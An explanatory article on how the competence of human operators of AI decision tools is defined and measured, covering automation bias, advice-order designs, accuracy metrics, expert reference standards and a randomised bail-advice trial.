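# Human operators of AI decision tools: how competent they are and how their performance is measured

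## Who the operators are and what it means for them to be competent

An AI decision tool is software that takes in the facts of one case and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended action. Hospitals, courts, child-welfare agencies and employers that use such tools often have an *operator*, a person who receives the tool's output and makes or approves the final decision. Institutions expect operators to benefit from the tool when it is right and to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have measured how well people do this since the 1990s, first in aircraft cockpits and later with AI, and their findings depend a good deal on what they measure.

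In Germany's breast-cancer screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 screening sites could do this with software from the company Vara, which includes an AI "safety net". The radiologist reads the scan first. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the AI model scores it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist must either change the assessment or reject the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with this software. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to further tests for 541 women and to 204 cancer diagnoses.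 They rejected the other 1,156 alerts.

The alert is the *advice*, the tool's output on one case. Rejecting it is an *override*, a final decision that departs from the advice. The *correct decision* is the answer researchers score the operator against, and they take it from a later outcome, a reference test or a panel of experts. Tissue samples supplied it for the women who had a biopsy, but it was still unknown for the 1,156 overrides when Eisemann and colleagues published. Only two to three years of follow-up could show whether those overrides had spared healthy women needless tests or had let cancers through.

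People other than the operator may also oversee a tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that flags possible bleeding in head CT scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reviews the flagged scan and decides on treatment is the operator. A senior radiologist may also audit past diagnoses, and a safety officer may watch for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. Those two jobs deal with records and trends, and someone could do them well without being good at judging individual cases.

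### Three abilities under one word

A hospital that promises that a "competent" doctor oversees its tool could mean that the doctor does the task well without the tool (*unaided skill*), reaches correct decisions while using it, or notices when it is wrong. These abilities match fairly well the three ways Gaube and colleagues describe for human oversight to reduce harm. In *handover*, a person takes over a task at which the tool has failed, which requires unaided skill. In *error detection*, a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the most demanding of the three, the person and tool together do better than either would alone.

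An invented example shows how an operator can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. Three caseworkers each sort the same 100 benefit claims into five categories. Their tool sorts 90 of the claims correctly and 10 incorrectly.

| Caseworker | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Wrong advice objected to (of 10) | Right advice objected to (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
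| A | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 55 | 73 | 8 | 20 |

Caseworker A is good at the job and never looks at the tool. Caseworker B accepts every recommendation, so B's 90 correct decisions are all due to the tool. If an update reduced the tool's score to 60, B's would also fall to 60. Caseworker C is good at spotting bad advice, objecting to 8 of the tool's 10 errors and only 20 of its 90 sound recommendations. But C must then enter a different answer, and C's own answers are poor. All 20 overrides of sound advice are wrong, and C chooses the right category in only 3 of the 8 justified overrides. That leaves C with 70 + 3 = 73 correct decisions, 17 fewer than B. If C could instead pass the 28 disputed claims to a specialist who got them all right, the total would be 70 + 28 = 98. So the value of C's ability to spot errors depends on what the office lets C do with disputed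 claims.

Real operators seem to have trouble telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger (2026) compared two arrangements on ten datasets from fields including medical diagnosis and the spotting of misinformation. In one, a person saw the AI's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. In the other, the person and the AI judged the case independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The independent arrangement was more accurate on all ten datasets. It also requires extra human labour, so the comparison is not quite like for like, but Berger attributes the difference in accuracy to people's limited ability to judge the advice.

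### Advice from the start, or answer first

Researchers present advice to operators in two main ways. In a *concurrent* design, the advice is on the screen from the start. In a *sequential* design, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, the operator answers first, then sees the advice and may revise. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical sequential design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again.

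In a sequential design, the operator's first answer gives an estimate of their unaided skill on the same case. Comparing it with the final answer shows who changed their answer, in which direction, and whether the advice justified the change. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a sequential experiment in radiography, participants gained 13.4 percentage points of accuracy on images where the AI was right and lost 4.8 points where it was wrong. Among students, the loss was 9.6 points. A single concurrent reading cannot produce these figures, because an operator whose answer matches the advice may have followed it or reached the same answer alone. Researchers who choose a concurrent design therefore need a comparison, such as a second group working without the tool, but they can see how people behave when the advice influences their view of the case from the start.

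Answering first also changes how people treat the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second 65%. With groups this small, that gap is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.07).

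The other comparison is more convincing. The tool flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above that threshold should look similar on the X-ray. Concurrent readers marked 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above, while sequential readers marked 25% and 40%. The increase was 28 points for concurrent readers and 15 for sequential readers, a difference that is hard to explain unless the flags influenced what readers marked.

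The sequential readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Keeping their first answers helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, sequential readers were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for concurrent readers. When the AI was right, they were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96% for concurrent readers. Overall accuracy was 90% for sequential readers and 91% for concurrent readers.

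*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used a sequential design, in which participants answer before seeing the advice, and only four used a concurrent one, in which they see it from the start (some used both). Twenty also relied on novices. If committing to an answer makes people hold on to it, the typical experiment may understate how readily operators follow bad advice in workplaces where they see it from the start.

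Real products can mix the two. Vara's safety net is sequential, but the software also puts a "normal" tag on scans it rates as clearly harmless, and radiologists can see that tag in their worklist before they open the scan.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice when other available information contradicts it, as when a radiologist sends a healthy woman for tests because of a mistaken alert. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims past a tumour in a scan the tool tagged as normal.

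The idea comes from aviation, where flight computers had taken over much of the navigating and fault-finding that pilots used to do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described both kinds of error in pilots' own reports, in flight simulations and in student experiments. Medical researchers later documented the same bias in doctors using decision software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

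In an early experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated missions, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

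Yet the students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly against 83.68 for the others. Judged by this total alone, the aid made them more competent, which is true in the second of the three senses. The experiment also shows why studies of omission errors need a control group, because people miss things without a tool too, and only the extra misses can be attributed to the tool.

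Such a count is not yet possible in the German screening programme. The software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists still found 20 cancers among them. Radiologists who never saw the tag may have found some of these, since for more than half of the women in that group only one of the two readers was using the AI software. Follow-up is needed to establish how many cancers both readers missed.

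Operators can also err by trusting a tool too little. In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies discuss both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject what an algorithm offers. Warning operators against one may push them towards the other, so counting only one kind of error is not enough to judge their performance.

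### Trust is not reliance

Many studies also ask operators how much they trust the tool. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while *reliance* is the observable act of following advice. Either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may greatly trust a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and that people who distrust a system may have to rely on it anyway.

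Skitka's students guessed, on average, that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who believed most firmly that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of omission and of commission (correlations of 0.44 and 0.59). This is one experiment with about 40 aided students, but it is a reason to doubt that a favourable questionnaire shows operators are using a tool well.

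Trust ratings are a poor measure of competence, partly because a rating is a single number for the whole tool, whereas a competent operator judges whether the tool is right in each case. An operator who rates a 94%-accurate tool six out of seven may be right about it overall and still accept every one of its mistakes. Operators' accounts of their own checking are also unreliable. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flying scenarios in computerised cockpits were prone to remember confirming signals that had never appeared.

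### What rests on the human check

These distinctions matter because institutions point to the operator when they justify using the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons: a person can step in when the system fails and can catch inaccurate or discriminatory output, someone remains accountable, and in some fields the law requires it. Gaube and colleagues observe that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that a badly designed check creates an illusion of control, in which the person carries the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions cases of harm that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

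The promise that operators will catch bad output depends on their noticing it. Professional examinations mostly test unaided skill, and Fogliato and colleagues noted that studies of AI in medical imaging have largely compared doctors working alone with doctors using the tool. An operator can do well on both measures and still be poor at noticing bad output, as caseworker B would be with somewhat better unaided skill.

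Ability is not enough either. Faas and colleagues adopt a philosophical account in which overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Their workshops show how easily working conditions can interfere. Psychologists and computer scientists were given 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which allows about 15 seconds each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Errors missed at that pace may be due more to the time limit than to the person checking.

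## Recall, precision and agreement with the correct decision

Whatever causes an operator's mistakes, researchers count them in much the same way, by comparing each final decision with the correct one. For yes-or-no decisions, the counts fit in a two-by-two table. Suppose an operator who sees a tool's advice reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer. The operator flags 90 scans for further tests, and 40 of those show cancer.

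| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 900 (true negatives) | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts. Doctors call recall *sensitivity* and precision *positive predictive value*.

| Measure | Meaning | The operator | Someone who flags nothing |
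|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% | 95% |
| Recall | Share of positive cases flagged | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of negative cases left unflagged | 900 ÷ 950 = 94.7% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of negative cases flagged | 50 ÷ 950 = 5.3% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 40 ÷ 90 = 44% | undefined |

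Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when positive cases are rare. Someone who flags nobody misses every cancer but still scores 95%, one point more than the operator, because they are right about all 950 healthy people.

A hospital that worries about missed cancers will look at recall. A patient whose scan the operator has flagged will care more about precision, the chance that the flag is right. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that recall is conditional on the patient's true condition, which nobody knows when the decision is made, while precision is conditional on the decision.

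Precision also changes with the share of positive cases, even if the operator reads exactly as well as before. If *m* is that share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision = *rm* ÷ (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*)). With recall and false-alarm rate fixed at the operator's 80% and 5.3%, 1,000 scans would give these results:

| Share of scans with cancer | Scans flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
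|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 80% | 13% | 94.6% |
| 5% | 90 | 80% | 44% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 426 | 80% | 94% | 87.4% |

A doctor can be right about most cases and still have low precision if positive cases are rare. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that a doctor who correctly classifies 90% of both positive and negative cases has a precision of 90% when half the cases are positive, but 8% when one in a hundred is positive. Adding positive cases to a study's test set will therefore make operators' measured precision higher than it would be in ordinary screening.

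*F1* is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. For the operator it is 2 × 40 ÷ (2 × 40 + 50 + 10) = 0.57. The formula leaves out the 900 true negatives, so F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If the task were to pick out the healthy scans, F1 for the same 1,000 decisions would be 0.97.

F1 can also rise while operators miss more cases. In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, three radiologists each searched scans containing 76 small breast cancers, for a total of 228 possible detections. They made 204 of these without the tool and 198 with it, but they raised fewer false alarms with the tool, so their F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.85. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even if they were real, F1 alone would not show whether the reduction in false alarms justified six more misses.

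### What a missed case costs

To judge such an exchange, someone has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose a colleague who flags more readily reads the same 1,000 scans and flags 200, 48 of them with cancer. The last two columns show the total harm when each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed cancer counts as 9 or 19.

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Harm if a miss counts as 9 | Harm if a miss counts as 19 |
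|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 | 50 | 94.0% | 0.57 | 140 | 240 |
| Colleague | 2 | 152 | 84.6% | 0.38 | 170 | 190 |

The colleague misses 8 fewer cancers than the operator but raises 102 more false alarms, so the colleague does better if a missed cancer is worse than about 13 false alarms. The operator scores higher on accuracy and F1 regardless of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

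Doctors can reasonably disagree about the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever that chance is at least 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that removes a cancer. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations. If doctors disagreed as widely about the scans in the example, their choice of ratio could reverse the ranking of the two readers.

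Some tools shift operators along this trade-off. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review, included seven studies of lung-cancer screening in which trained radiologists generally had higher recall and lower specificity with a tool than without. For scans suspicious enough to suggest lung cancer, recall rose by 3 to 7 percentage points and specificity fell by 6 to 8. If 10 in every 1,000 people screened had cancer, a 5-point rise in recall and a 7-point fall in specificity would mean about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

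### Multi-reader studies and the ROC curve

The operator and the colleague may be equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue and differ only in how suspicious they must be before they flag a scan. To measure skill separately from this threshold, researchers in medical imaging ask each *reader* (the person judging the images) to rate their suspicion of each scan, for instance from 0 to 100. They then calculate the recall and the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off and plot one against the other, which gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve.

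The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a reader gives two cancers scores of 80 and 30, and two healthy scans 40 and 10, the cancer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can improve without a clear change in decisions. The six radiologists in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* raised their area from 0.921 to 0.953 when they used an AI tool, a statistically significant increase. Their recall rose from 94.2% to 96.3% and their specificity from 64.0% to 71.6%, but neither change was statistically significant.

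A *multi-reader, multi-case study* is a common way to test whether a tool helps. Several readers judge the same cases with and without the tool, usually weeks apart so that they forget the images, and researchers compare the two ROC areas. The analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both readers and cases, since different readers or cases might have given a different result.

In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) recruited 61 readers from 17 countries to judge scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant prostate cancer. The correct diagnosis came from biopsy or surgery for most of the men, and from at least three years of follow-up for the 61 who had no biopsy. The researchers divided the readers and scans into six groups, so that 8 to 11 readers judged each set of 60 scans.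 Each reader judged half of their set with the AI tool and half without it, then judged the whole set again after a four-week break with the conditions swapped.

The average ROC area was 0.882 without the tool and 0.916 with it. The tool alone scored 0.947. At the usual cut-off for calling a scan positive, recall rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Given the share of men with cancer, these rates give a precision of about 48% without the tool and 50% with it. Twilt and colleagues chose a tool that had already performed well on patients from the same collection, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

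A smaller study of prostate scans, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference. Six readers judged scans from 100 patients, and the ROC area was 0.86 without the tool and 0.87 with it. The readers scored each scan without the tool, then immediately looked at its output. They changed only 35 of their 600 scores (6%), whereas 33% of scores in the study by Twilt and colleagues differed between the two readings.

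Part of that 33% is probably ordinary inconsistency, since a radiologist who rereads a scan a month later will not always give it the same score. But the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment were reluctant to change answers they had just given, so a study without a break between readings may understate a tool's influence in practice. Ponsiglione and colleagues had only 26 cancers in their study, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Twilt and colleagues found.

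At the other extreme, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 0.689 to 0.909. Thirteen physicians each read all 750 images twice, looking for abnormalities. The researchers scored only eight findings and did not tell the physicians which eight. But the tool's display listed its results for those of the eight that applied to the image, so some of the gain may come from telling physicians what to look for. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

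A third of the images in that study were abnormal. With the tool, the physicians' recall was 88.5% and their specificity 87.9%, which gives a precision of about 79% on this set. If one image in a hundred were abnormal, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 7%.

### Averages over a group

All these figures are averages, and individual readers can be far from them. Among Morisset and colleagues' physicians, the gain in recall ranged from 18 to 66 percentage points. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers gained a mean of 0.079 in ROC area, but two of them gained only 0.04 and one gained 0.16.

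Individual results varied most in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a study of a bowel obstruction in children. Its three radiologists had an average specificity of 77.1% without the tool, but one scored 55% and the other two 87.2% and 89%. With the tool, the average rose to 93%. The radiologist who started at 55% gained 37.6 points, and the other two gained an average of about 5. A hospital that relied on the average would have overestimated one radiologist's specificity by 22 points and expected the tool to help the other two far more than it did.

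### Kappa and three kinds of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases on which two sets of answers match. The operator's decisions match the correct ones on 94% of scans, so percentage agreement here is the same as accuracy. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because the operator leaves 91% of scans unflagged and 95% of scans are healthy. If the operator's 90 flags fell on scans at random, the expected agreement would be 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.869.

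*Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.94 − 0.869) ÷ (1 − 0.869) = 0.54. Someone who flags nothing gets a kappa of 0, which reflects their performance more fairly than their 95% accuracy does.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the scale that Ponsiglione and colleagues use, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels can be misleading because kappa also depends on the share of positive cases. An operator with the same recall and specificity as in the example would have a kappa of 0.21 if 1% of scans showed cancer and 0.75 if half did.

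"Agreement" can mean agreement with the correct decision, with the tool or with other operators. If a tool is right 80% of the time, two operators who accept all its recommendations agree with the tool and with each other on every case, but with the correct decision on 80% of cases. Raees and Papangelis note that matching the tool does not show whether a person was right.

High agreement between operators is good only if they agree on the right answers. Operators who copy the same mistakes also agree more, so agreement has to be checked against accuracy. In Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without a tool. With the tool, their agreement with one another rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Their accuracy also rose, from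 83.2% to 91.7%, so they were mostly converging on correct diagnoses.

### When experts supply the correct answer

When there is no biopsy or later outcome to settle a case, researchers often ask a panel of experts. Morisset and colleagues, for example, took the majority view of three. Any mistake by the panel then affects every measure. If 10 of the operator's 50 false alarms were really cancers that the panel had overlooked, the operator's true recall would be 83% instead of 80%, precision 56% instead of 44%, and kappa 0.64 instead of 0.54. Olayinka (2026) notes in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* that, for this reason, reporting guidelines prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" when the labels are uncertain.

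A divided panel also limits how well anyone can score. Elangovan and colleagues reason that if three of five experts say a disease is present, another expert with similar training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, which is also that expert's expected accuracy on such cases. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 63% when it split three to two.

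Experts and weaker performers therefore become hard to tell apart on split cases. In spotting medical devices such as tubes in the X-rays, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 on unanimous cases and 0.72 on split ones, while four AI models scored about 0.76 on both. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of panel agreement.

Changing the source of the correct answers can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a tool. The students' scores rose significantly with the tool, from 60.4% to 65.3%, when measured against the labels in the public database that supplied the images. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same images, and this panel judged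 23 of them too borderline to call. On the other 27, where calling every image arthritic would have scored 77.8%, the students scored 78.4% without the tool and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result changed mainly because the 23 borderline images were left out. On the remaining 27, the gain was not significant under the original labels either. But there was still no significant gain when Baltay and colleagues put the 23 images back and counted them all as healthy, or all as arthritic. The tool was trained on the database's labels, and it helped most on the images the panel could not classify, where it moved students towards the database's answer. Neither set of labels is clearly better, because the three panel members agreed only modestly among themselves (a kappa of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present).

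A more serious problem arises when the panel has seen the tool's output. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 quotations from community discussions by theme, and took the majority view of five workers as correct. The language model GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of workers who had labelled the quotations unaided, and 0.79 when the same GPT-4 labels were compared with those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective, and experts might be harder to sway than these crowdworkers.

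Olayinka analysed the work of five experts who marked cell nuclei on breast-cancer slides, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. Olayinka compared their marks with the output of a different AI system, whose suggestions they had not seen. Average agreement with that system was 55% both times, but 20% of the individual judgements switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it, in almost equal numbers each way. Some of the switches could be due to practice, since the unaided round always came first, or to ordinary inconsistency. Even so, an unchanged average is weak evidence that suggestions did not affect a panel's labels.

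When a panel has adopted the tool's mistakes, operators are marked wrong for correcting those mistakes and right for accepting them, in the cases where their judgement matters most. If the panel in the earlier example overlooked the ten cancers because the tool had missed them too, an operator who caught them would be recorded as raising ten extra false alarms, while a colleague who followed the tool on the same scans would be credited with ten correct decisions.

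## Judging decisions when the right answer is not observed

A biopsy, later follow-up or an expert panel gives researchers some answer to score each decision against. With bail, many of the answers never become available. Suppose a judge can either release an arrested person on a promise to return to court or demand a cash deposit first. Court records later show whether police rearrested a person released on a promise, but nobody learns what a person told to pay a deposit would have done if released without it. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision under study determines which cases get an answer.

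In the two-by-two table, a "positive" is someone who would commit a new crime if released, and demanding cash is equivalent to flagging a scan. Researchers can count the false negatives and true negatives among people released without having to pay, but they know only the total number of people who had to pay. Recall and precision both require the number of true positives, so researchers cannot calculate either. Waiting would help with the rejected alerts in German breast screening, but it does not help here. Some people pay and leave jail, but their behaviour with money at stake does not show how they would have behaved without it.

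One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that people asked for cash bail would have behaved like released people of the same age and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, explain why this can mislead. Judges also respond to things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the people they ask for cash may be riskier than their files suggest. Suppose 20% of released people with a certain record commit new crimes, but 40% of those asked for cash with the same record would have done so if released. This method would then count 80 of every 100 cash demands as unnecessary, when the true number is 60.

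Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work the review describes, relied on courts assigning cases at random to judges who differ in leniency. This let them compare defendants jailed by strict judges with similar defendants released by lenient ones. No such comparison is possible for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions for them.

### Hiding the advice at random

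Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid the problem by testing only whether a judge is right more often with advice than without it, not how often the judge is right. Their data come from a randomised trial run in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

At a person's first hearing there, a court commissioner (the researchers say "judge") chooses between a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, and *cash bail*. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the person's age and nine facts about their charges and criminal history. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The commissioner received a printout of the scores and recommendation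 in a randomly chosen half of hearings, but the researchers knew what the tool recommended in all of them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define the correct decision by whether the defendant would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. They express both as shares of all cases, so the two add up to the *error rate*, the share of decisions that are wrong.

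The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the slides of a talk by one of the researchers, gives the counts:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (*a*) | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime (*b*) | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |
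| All cases | 943 | 948 |

### Why the difference is known when neither rate is

The error rate is *a* + *c*, where *c* is the share of all cases in which the commissioner imposed cash bail on someone who would have committed no new crime if released on a signature bond. The value of *c* is unknown. It could be anything from zero to the share of all cases given cash bail, so the error rate without advice could be between 22% and 48%.

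Let *s* be the share of people who would commit no new crime if given a signature bond. Each of them received either a signature bond, and is counted in *b*, or cash bail, and is counted in *c*. So *s* = *b* + *c*, which means *c* = *s* − *b*, and the error rate is *a* + *s* − *b*.

Nobody knows *s* either. But chance alone decided which hearings had the printout, so *s* is the same in both groups, apart from random variation. When researchers subtract one error rate from the other, it cancels:

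(*a* with advice + *s* − *b* with advice) − (*a* without + *s* − *b* without) = (change in *a*) − (change in *b*)

Only people who received signature bonds remain in the formula, and their outcomes are on record. In Dane County, *a* fell by 1.07 percentage points and *b* rose by 0.67, so the error rate changed by −1.07 − 0.67 = −1.74 points. If *s* were 60%, the error rates would be 29.99% without advice and 28.25% with it. If *s* were 75%, they would be 44.99% and 43.25%, which is the same 1.74-point difference.

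The same method works if one kind of error is worse than the other. If an unnecessary demand for cash is *w* times as bad as a new crime after release, the change in total harm is (change in *a*) − *w* × (change in *b*). With *w* = 2, the change is −1.07 − 1.34 = −2.41 points.

These figures illustrate the method and are not the published estimates, which adjust for the characteristics of the people arrested. The data also differ slightly. In the slides, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 25% in the published paper.

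### What the cancellation depends on

The method does not depend on how commissioners reach their decisions, and they may use information that researchers never see. It does require that every case have some chance of being in either group and that the printout in one case not affect decisions in another. If a commissioner learned from the printouts and applied the lesson in hearings without a printout, the difference between the groups would shrink. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only first arrests to make such spillover less likely.

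The most demanding assumption is that the advice affects people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. Otherwise *s* could differ between the groups and would no longer cancel. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this could happen if the judge told people about the recommendation and that changed their behaviour. Commissioners did sometimes mention it. At one hearing, PBS Wisconsin reported, the commissioner said in front of the defendant that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". It is hard to know whether such remarks changed anyone's behaviour.

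Supervision after release is a more serious concern. The county's Pretrial Services office supervised some of the people released, and the tool also recommended how closely. Commissioners rarely set the level themselves. When they did not, according to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the office used the tool's recommended level in cases with a printout and its own judgment in cases without one. The tool could therefore affect released people's behaviour without changing the bail decision.

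Even a small effect of this kind could account for the whole difference of 1.74 points. Suppose the tool's supervision levels kept 10 of the 705 people released in the advice group from committing a new crime. Those 10 would move from *a* to *b*, and the calculated error rate would fall by 2.1 points although no bail decision had improved.

The prosecution and defence lawyers also received the printout. If it changed their arguments, and those arguments changed the commissioner's decision, the cancellation still works because the effect passes through that decision. But the result then reflects the whole hearing, not just the commissioner's use of the advice.

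### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

A county might also want to know whether the tool would do better without the commissioner. No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, but researchers can compare the tool's recommendations with the commissioners' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the counts for the 943 cases without advice:

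| | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the commissioner and the tool agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so those cases do not affect the comparison. The outcome is on record for the 195 cases where only the tool recommended cash bail, because the commissioner released the person. Nobody knows which was right in the 89 cases where only the commissioner chose cash bail.

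Researchers can still work out the best and worst possible results for the tool. The commissioner was right every time if all 89 people would have committed new crimes on a signature bond, and the tool was right every time if none would have. The true difference in error rates lies between these extremes, which are 2 × 89 ÷ 943 = 19 percentage points apart. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining both groups. The range is narrower when the tool recommends a signature bond in fewer of the cases where the commissioner imposes cash bail.

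Even wide bounds can settle a question. The tool alone would have demanded cash unnecessarily from everyone among the 195 who committed no new crime. The commissioner demanded cash from 89 people whom the tool would have released. So if more than 89 of the 195 committed no new crime, the tool would have made more unnecessary demands across the two groups, even if all 89 of the commissioner's demands were unnecessary.

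Ben-Michael and colleagues found a difference in that direction. The tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner, while the difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. Among non-white people, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher. Across all groups, commissioners did better than the tool if an unnecessary demand for cash was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after release. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

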